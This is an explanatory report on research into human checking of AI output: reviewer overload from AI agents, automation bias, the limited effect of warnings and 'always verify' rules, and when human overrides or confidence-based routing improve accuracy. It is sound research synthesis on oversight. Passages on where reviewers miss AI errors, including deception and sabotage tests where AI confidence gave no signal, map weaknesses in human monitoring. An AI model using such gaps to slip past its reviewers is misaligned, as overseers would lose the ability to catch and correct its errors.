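Employees responded by spending more of their effort managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model. An automatic classifier estimated this from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. It counted planning, monitoring and documenting as well as reviewing, so the figure covers more than checking. The figure is a share of sessions, although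 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives it as a share of employees' time.

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a human, which shows that people set the pace of the work. An idle agent may cost the company very little, though, and Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

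All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the agents in question. It did not release the raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. It also tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to tell the effects of AI from those of growth. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic's staff also probably know these tools better than most people do. A typical firm's agents will produce less text, but its employees may be slower to spot what is wrong with it.

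### When output outgrows the reviewers

A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) within a year. Using records of 802 developers, the researchers found that the company met this target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

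In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests after their firms adopted AI agents. But the firms did not complete significantly more tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

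On average, reviewers in those firms kept doing their job and a backlog built up. At the company with the target, people kept the work moving by reviewing it less. An organisation that tracked only how fast changes went through would prefer the reduced review, and could even mistake it for more efficient checking. A strict verification-first norm is supposed to keep review thorough even when a backlog builds up, so a manager who adopts one should expect much of the time saved on writing to go to review.

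It is less clear that the lighter reviews did any harm. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. Anthropic's study likewise found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compared five coding agents on popular open-source projects, found that their changes needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones. These findings are evidence against default distrust, though they cover only errors that somebody noticed.

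Reviewers can have more work even if the error rate per line stays the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the amount of code submitted by regular contributors to the open-source AI projects it examined grew by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. At the same error rate, a contributor's colleagues would now have nearly three times as many errors to find. Review comments per thousand lines fell, even on changes with no detected AI use, so the extra volume may be drawing reviewers' attention away from human work too.

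### The checking moves to the recipient

Inside a company, a manager can at least see both the time AI saves and the time spent checking its output. But the work often leaves the team that produced it, and a stranger or a colleague checks it. *AI Debt* (2026) describes under-verified AI output as a debt that one person runs up and another frequently has to pay, and lists judges, teachers, clients and colleagues among those who pay.

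In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe how an office worker with no expertise in a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert for a "sanity check" that takes hours. Drawing on an industry panel, they write that the creator of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed.

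The reversal can happen without reviewers working longer on each report. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the review still takes two hours, the reviewer's share of the work rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer's workload grows when the creator uses the time saved to write more reports. In eight hours, the creator can now write 16 reports, which need 32 hours of review. Tate and Yang report that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go".

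Academic reviewers have less control over what arrives. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions at its two previous editions. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A referee may be the first person to work through such a paper's argument.

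Correct output can overload people as well. AI systems now find security flaws in software faster than maintainers can repair them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some of those reports were presumably recent, so the backlog may shrink. But a maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and test it, and one who dismissed the reports as probably wrong would leave real flaws unrepaired.

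The burden of checking is also heavier where a model serves its users poorly. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had received unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the rest. The survey covered whether people checked and how many sources they used, but not how long checking took or what they paid for the mobile data.

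### Cheap output and scarce checking

In each of these cases, the sender decides how much to send and the recipient does most of the checking. If a report takes half an hour to produce, it is worth sending, from the sender's point of view, whenever they expect to gain more than half an hour's worth from it, even if checking it takes up a colleague's whole afternoon. Economists call a burden like this, which falls on someone outside the decision, a negative externality.

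*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies this reasoning to the whole economy, sorting tasks by how much they cost to automate and how much the results cost to verify. The dangerous tasks are those that AI can do almost for free but humans can't afford to check. A company may still profit from releasing such work unchecked, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. The paper recommends making companies liable for the damage, because asking them to be more careful won't remove that incentive.

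The supply of people who can check may shrink too. People learn to judge work by first doing routine work, which AI is now taking over. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in the roles most exposed to AI. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. A shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to appear, so neither figure shows that one has begun.

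The argument's weak point is its assumption that checking will keep needing human time. It will when somebody has to read and understand the output, but an automated test needs very little human time once someone has written it. Companies can also use one AI to review another's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that this creates false confidence, because two similar systems may miss the same errors. The company that He and colleagues studied relied heavily on automated review and did not have to repair more code afterwards. This is some evidence against the warning, but not strong evidence, because errors that every reviewer misses may take a long time to surface.

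### Asking the producer for proof

If checking takes the recipient a lot of time, the obvious solution is for the producer to supply the proof. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asks when AI-written pull requests come with "independent, verifiable assurance" and when they only pass the uncertainty on to reviewers. Independence matters because an agent that misunderstands how refunds work will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its code will pass them.

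Mathematics comes closest to this standard. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls it a sound and deterministic verifier. Its result doesn't depend on whether the proof's author was careful or honest. The reader doesn't have to follow the argument, but does have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. That can take expertise, though usually much less time than checking a long proof.

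Producers don't always supply this evidence, even in mathematics. When OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, about 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People had to check the other roughly 400 in the ordinary way. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Requiring formal proofs would spare referees much work, but it would also exclude correct papers whose authors couldn't produce one.

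STOC instead chose rules that make submitting harder. It limits each author to five papers, publishes the submissions under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Recording a video takes a person's own time, and explaining a proof in public without understanding it is embarrassing. The rules return some of the burden to the people who create it. Yet the number of submissions roughly doubled with the rules in force, although it might have risen further without them. A good video also shows only that an author understands the argument, so a referee still has to check whether it is correct.

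For most software, the evidence is weaker than a formal proof. The billing team can require tests with every change, and can write some of them itself so that those tests don't share the agent's mistakes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 38% of developers reported relying on automated tests or similar checks when they reviewed agent-written code, so many teams could probably save reviewing time this way. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and even a formal proof covers only the property it states. A proof that the program never refunds more than the customer paid wouldn't show that the refund goes to the right customer.

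AI systems that carry out research often don't supply what a reviewer needs. Ding and colleagues examined 24 of them and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. The survey also ranks formal proof as the strongest kind of evidence, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and places human judgment in the bottom group with the opinion of another model. A norm that requires a human check may therefore be requiring one of the weaker kinds of evidence.

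Sometimes, though, human judgment is the only check there is. A lawyer's AI tool could attach a copy of every case it cites to prove that the cases exist and the quotations are accurate, but it could not prove in the same way that the argument is persuasive. Similarly, a memo recommending one supplier over another can include prices and delivery records, but the reader still has to judge whether the advice is sound.

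## Telling overseers to be skeptical

Where human judgment is the only check, organisations often try to sharpen it by telling people to be skeptical. The instruction is easy to add to a policy or a training course, or to display under a chat window. It may help overseers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, or it may only make them reject more of both.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

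The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with an experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and the worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

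Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half could reject it with one click. The first group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, which is the finding the Safety Report cites. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort made them more reluctant to reject figures without making their work less accurate. An organisation that makes reviewers justify every rejection should expect a similar effect.

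An AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while people's confidence in their answers more than doubled. When the advice appeared unrequested, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it.

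Financial incentives helped a little in one experiment, which paid people ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. People with access to the AI then consulted it less and answered correctly 16% of the time instead of 11%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people who faced the same stakes without an AI. Following a usually reliable adviser is sensible, but the researchers had set this AI up to fail. The figures therefore show how people behave when an AI performs poorly, not how often that happens.

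*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that keeps getting things wrong. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer.

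When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right won the last argument 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong won 61%. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. A later experiment made persuasion harder by ending with a question that the student had answered correctly and with near certainty. With feedback, the reliable chatbot talked 67% of students out of the right answer, and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

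The students who got no feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated the unreliable chatbot as having made more mistakes, but they didn't carry those doubts over to the last question. The instructions had warned every student that the chatbot might be wrong and told them to "think critically" about its advice. Because every student got this warning, the experiments can't show how much it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough.

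Most of these participants were students or online workers with little at stake. Professionals doing their own jobs may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that matched their work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with an AI's help. They changed their judgment in favor of the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

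*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found the opposite problem. Members of the US Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Studies disagree partly because they count errors differently. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants look too suspicious or too trusting depending on the count. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and accepted wrong advice in only 15.3%, but they accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected only about 28% of the correct advice. The two counts differ because a reliable AI gives people many more chances to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

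### Whether skeptics are better judges

The best evidence for skepticism also comes from Beck and colleagues. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall. The researchers conclude that skeptics detect errors more reliably, but the skeptics also rejected more correct figures.

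Four of the task's seven figures were wrong, which favored suspicious participants. Rejecting every figure unread would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure would have scored 43%. If extra suspicion made people reject ten percentage points more of the wrong figures and ten points more of the correct ones, their accuracy in this task would rise by about 1.4 points. If only 2% of the figures were wrong, as in the billing example, the same change would lower their accuracy by 9.6 points. The skeptics may have been better at telling correct figures from wrong ones, but extra suspicion alone could also have raised their accuracy. The researchers didn't assign people's attitudes at random, so the result can't show what would happen if a manager told enthusiasts to be skeptical.

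Other studies suggest that a general tendency to resist AI has a downside. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In the one about art, people who held up better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to show that a tendency to reject advice helps when the person is more accurate than the AI and hurts when the AI is more accurate. So default distrust suits an expert with a mediocre tool much better than a novice with a good one, although organisations probably worry more about the novice.

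### General warnings

The standard warning under a chatbot's answers had no visible effect on medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed them an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Students who also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

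These students already gave the AI's advice about half the weight people typically give advice in such experiments, so the notice had little room to lower it further. The trial was also fairly small, and its results are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial couldn't show whether the notice helped anyone judge better.

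*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger warning. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Before the article, some participants read a passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. The first experiment also tested ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer, which changed neither trust in AI-generated information nor the article's influence.

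The warning thus made people more skeptical without clearly reducing their reliance. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

Their second experiment supports this explanation. After the article, some participants read a correction saying that its evidence was largely incorrect and describing the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence, and when participants got both the warning and the correction, the researchers could no longer detect any influence. So suspicion seems to help people who also learn what to be suspicious of. The warning alone may have helped a little too, since the correction alone did not work significantly better.

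The most favourable result for a verification reminder comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which asked 400 online workers to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. People answered alone, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". On the logic questions, this group followed good advice more often than the control group and bad advice less often, which is consistent with an increase in sensitivity. The reminder brought no such improvement on the jars. The group's final answers were not significantly more accurate in either task.

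The results may have differed between the tasks because someone who doubts an argument about a logic question can check it by rereading the question, but someone who doubts an estimate of the beans can only guess again. The two other interventions in the experiment were to highlight words that the model was unsure of and to leave out the final answer so that people had to work it out. On the logic questions, both made people resist bad advice but also tended to make them resist good advice. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that never changes.

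Longer training doesn't seem to make people immune to wrong advice either. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. But all the physicians had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

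Misinformation researchers have encountered the same tradeoff between catching what is false and rejecting what is true. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people found headlines less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, whether or not the headlines were true. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* notes that warnings seldom eliminate the influence of misinformation and sometimes produce general skepticism. The effect of a warning can also depend on people's politics. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt a story that suited their views but not one that didn't, and had the reverse effect on Republicans.

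The headline studies are a fair guide to oversight only when a warning makes overseers more suspicious without changing how they check. Checking is an overseer's job, and overseers often have the means to do it, whereas people who read headlines rarely investigate them.

### Telling people where a system fails

A more specific warning would tell overseers which outputs to doubt. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had help from a simulated AI, and some had that help plus a description whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI handled badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Each task had two such groups of items.

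In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people without an AI. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without the descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues credit the descriptions with better error-finding across all three tasks, but error-finding clearly improved in only one of the six flagged groups, a pair of similar woodpecker species. The AI alone had made people worse at telling the two species apart than they were without help, and the descriptions reversed that effect. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed smaller improvements elsewhere.

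Much of the benefit came from items without a description. People followed the AI more on these, and it was right about 95% of them. So the descriptions helped partly by showing people where they could trust the AI. An instruction to distrust everything can't do this, because it applies equally to the woodpeckers and to the birds the AI identifies reliably. The billing team could write such a description if its records showed that the agent often mishandled refunds but rarely got help pages wrong. Somebody would have to keep it current, since a model update could fix the old weakness and introduce a new one.

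Even a correct description won't help people who can't recognise the error when they see it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was mistyped, for example with two digits swapped, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Knowing the rules would have helped with both the hard errors and that table, whereas more suspicion would have helped with the errors but made workers more likely to reject the correct figure.

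### Whether "always verify" teaches people to trust

Unlike a warning, an instruction to verify makes people check the tool's outputs, and what they find should teach them how far to trust it. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that students learn the wrong lesson. Universities that tell students to check every output hope that they will keep finding mistakes and so learn to be skeptical. But as models improve, mistakes that students can catch become rare, and those that remain are the plausible ones in areas where checking was always hardest. A student who misses such a mistake concludes that the output was fine and trusts the tool a little more.

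Rowe adds that the habit of checking will itself fade. Psychologists call this extinction, the weakening of a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. Checking takes effort, and if it almost never finds a problem, people who are required to check will feel they have wasted that effort hundreds of times. Rowe would instead teach students to recognise which claims they can check independently, and to check where the result will show them whether checking was worthwhile.

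Some of the growing trust is justified because the model has improved, but trust can grow faster than reliability. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors. The reviewer finds an error in 4% of checks. A new version is wrong only 2% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the reviewer catches only 20% of them. The reviewer now finds an error in 0.4% of checks. To the reviewer, the model looks ten times better, although its error rate has fallen only by a factor of two and a half. A reviewer who makes ten checks a day would find about one error every five working weeks and miss about four others in that time.

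The experiments by Jones and colleagues support part of this argument. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right went from changing 80% of minds in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. When it then argued for a wrong answer, it convinced 96% of the students, who had good reason to trust it by then. Liu's reanalysis of a chess study found something similar over a longer series of decisions. When the AI's advice suddenly got worse, the players' results dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

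But people don't seem to need repeated checking to become trusting. Among students who got no feedback, trust was high in the first conversation and did not grow. Beck and colleagues also found no sign that a few checks that turn up no errors make people careless. The first three figures each worker saw were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how many errors the worker caught afterwards. However, three checks are far fewer than the months of fruitless checking Rowe has in mind, and nobody told the workers whether their judgments had been right. Neither experiment measured whether people keep checking once checks stop finding errors, so the claim that they will stop is plausible but untested here.

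The experiments show that learning the tool was wrong can make people less trusting. Students told to think critically were still susceptible to the unreliable chatbot, but revealing four answers made them much more resistant. A check can provide that feedback only if it exposes the error. Otherwise the feedback has to come from somewhere else. The billing company can tell a reviewer when a change they approved later charges a customer twice. It can't give such feedback on a memo that recommends one supplier over another, because nobody may ever find out how the other supplier would have performed.

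## Checking answers: when human overrides help and when they harm

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI's answer can override it, replacing it with their own. A strict verification-first norm lets the human make the final decision every time. This makes decisions more accurate only if the human is right more often than the AI when they disagree.

Suppose a checker answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, the checker alone will be right on 8 and the AI alone will be right on 18. If the checker overrides the AI in all 26 disagreements, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, because 18 of the 26 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. Overrides can still help if someone can identify the questions on which the checker is more accurate than the AI.

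### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at Google DeepMind to find such questions. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini, Google's AI model, had given to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three specially trained raters had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

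The researchers then compared online workers with an AI rater that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict, from 50% for an even split to 100% for full agreement.

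Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the workers who had rated the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Letting the human vote replace the AI's verdict on every sentence would therefore have produced about 136 more wrong verdicts. (The paper's appendix puts the human vote at 84.7%, which would reduce this to about 58.)

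The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences. The human vote was more accurate than the AI on these, so the researchers used the human verdict for them and the AI's verdict for the rest.

| Who gives the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human vote on every sentence | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI on every sentence | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with a human vote on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
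| AI, with a human vote on the 280 after seeing evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Unaided humans added about 30 correct verdicts while looking at only 15% of the sentences. This worked because the AI was wrong more often when its runs disagreed, so its confidence was a useful guide to which sentences needed checking. It also helped that people found somewhat different sentences hard, so their accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the doubtful ones. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human vote about 82%, so overrides there would have lowered accuracy.

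The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But a range of other cut-offs also did better than the AI alone.

### Why help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues tested what would help the human raters by giving separate groups different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences. Individuals without help were right 67.3% of the time in this round, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. No other form of help raised accuracy significantly.

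The quotations raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached up to 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, despite several warnings that the material could mislead them. Unlike a wrong verdict, a quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Every form of help also made the workers slower.

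The 91.3% in the table comes from a larger group that saw the quotations. Some of its members had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Practice helped in the next round, when unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because experienced workers could find the same evidence themselves. Showing workers everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

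The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, so following it would lower a better rater's accuracy more. If the AI's mistakes and the raters' mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 43% of its disagreements with a typical worker from the earlier round, but only 35% of those with a practised worker. A company that uses AI to help its reviewers therefore needs to retest whether the AI helps as the reviewers improve.

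Even the practised workers were less accurate than the AI when they judged all 1,918 sentences, with or without its help. They improved accuracy only when the system limited them to the doubtful sentences.

### Finding the cases where humans know better

This kind of routing helped much less on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, and a majority vote of online workers got 49.9% right. The best routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size.

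Few overrides could have helped, because the workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even perfect routing therefore could not have raised accuracy above about 78%. Those questions were also hard to find. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. This is a serious weakness for oversight, where a confident wrong answer about deception may be the error that matters most.

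The workers and the AI did catch different things in some of those tests. In one, people were better at recognising social manipulation and the AI was better at detecting technical threats. In another, people recognised warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A company might therefore do better to route cases by type. For example, the billing team could send a person every change that affects how customers are charged, however confident the agent is. Experts would probably have found more of the AI's mistakes than these workers did, especially on the specialist questions.

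### People with AI, compared with AI alone

Most trials of AI assistance compare how well people do with the AI and without it. To show whether people's overrides help, a trial also has to measure how well the AI does by itself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people using AI with people alone and with AI alone. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which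 people alone were 55% accurate, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%.

The losses came mainly from decision tasks, whereas human-AI combinations did well at creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. People may have become better at working with AI, or newer systems may have been easier to work with.

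A newer review suggests the problem has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between studies. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

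A manager who compared reviewers' accuracy before and after they got an AI tool would usually see an improvement, and could easily credit the reviewers' overrides even if those overrides were making the AI's answers worse.

People may gain more from working with an AI than from just accepting or rejecting its answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they could interact with an AI, and that they gained even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. A reviewer asked to approve a finished answer is closer to the second situation. Letting reviewers question the agent and try alternatives might make their checks more productive, but also longer.

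### Rejecting advice that is right

People reject a lot of good AI advice even when nobody has told them to distrust it. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists examining skin lesions and doctors performing colonoscopies. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

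People kept their own answer most of the time whether the AI was right or wrong, so the second figure doesn't by itself show good judgment. In every 100 cases, people and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in 13. Because people so rarely switched to the AI's answer, they were right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, compared with 21 if they had followed the AI every time.

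The paper proposes instead that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. In simulations with the same data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. On these averages, the second person was right about as often as the AI, so most of the benefit came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The arrangement also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

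The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had some experience of buying used cars and judged whether asking prices were reasonable. When they overrode the AI, they changed about two right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer they corrected. As a result, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the written specifications. They followed the AI more often, but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

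People may also undervalue a tool they have seen work well. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents.

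If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. They therefore bid much too little for the reliable tool and only slightly too little for the unreliable one. But participants had to write the tool's instructions, so some may have doubted their own ability to use it. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

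### Professionals who override algorithms

Professional training does not reliably teach people when to override an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, and experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. These radiologists needed to override more often. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions that were right. A rule that makes all radiologists more suspicious of AI would help them reject wrong suggestions but lead them to discount correct ones even more.

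In hiring, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, apparently because the better AI made them less inclined to look closely. This somewhat supports a rule that requires a real check, if the recruiter can spot what the AI missed.

Overrides are harder to judge in real courts and companies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) points out that records of judges' and doctors' decisions show how they rely on algorithms but not how they weigh the advice. Outcomes are often missing too. If a judge rejects an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, or a recruiter turns down an applicant the algorithm favoured, nobody learns whether the override was right.

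Gor and colleagues avoided this problem by studying experts on questions with known answers. They ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On the questions teams answered jointly, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence, and gave a final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI's answer was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% if the team had always picked the better AI answer.

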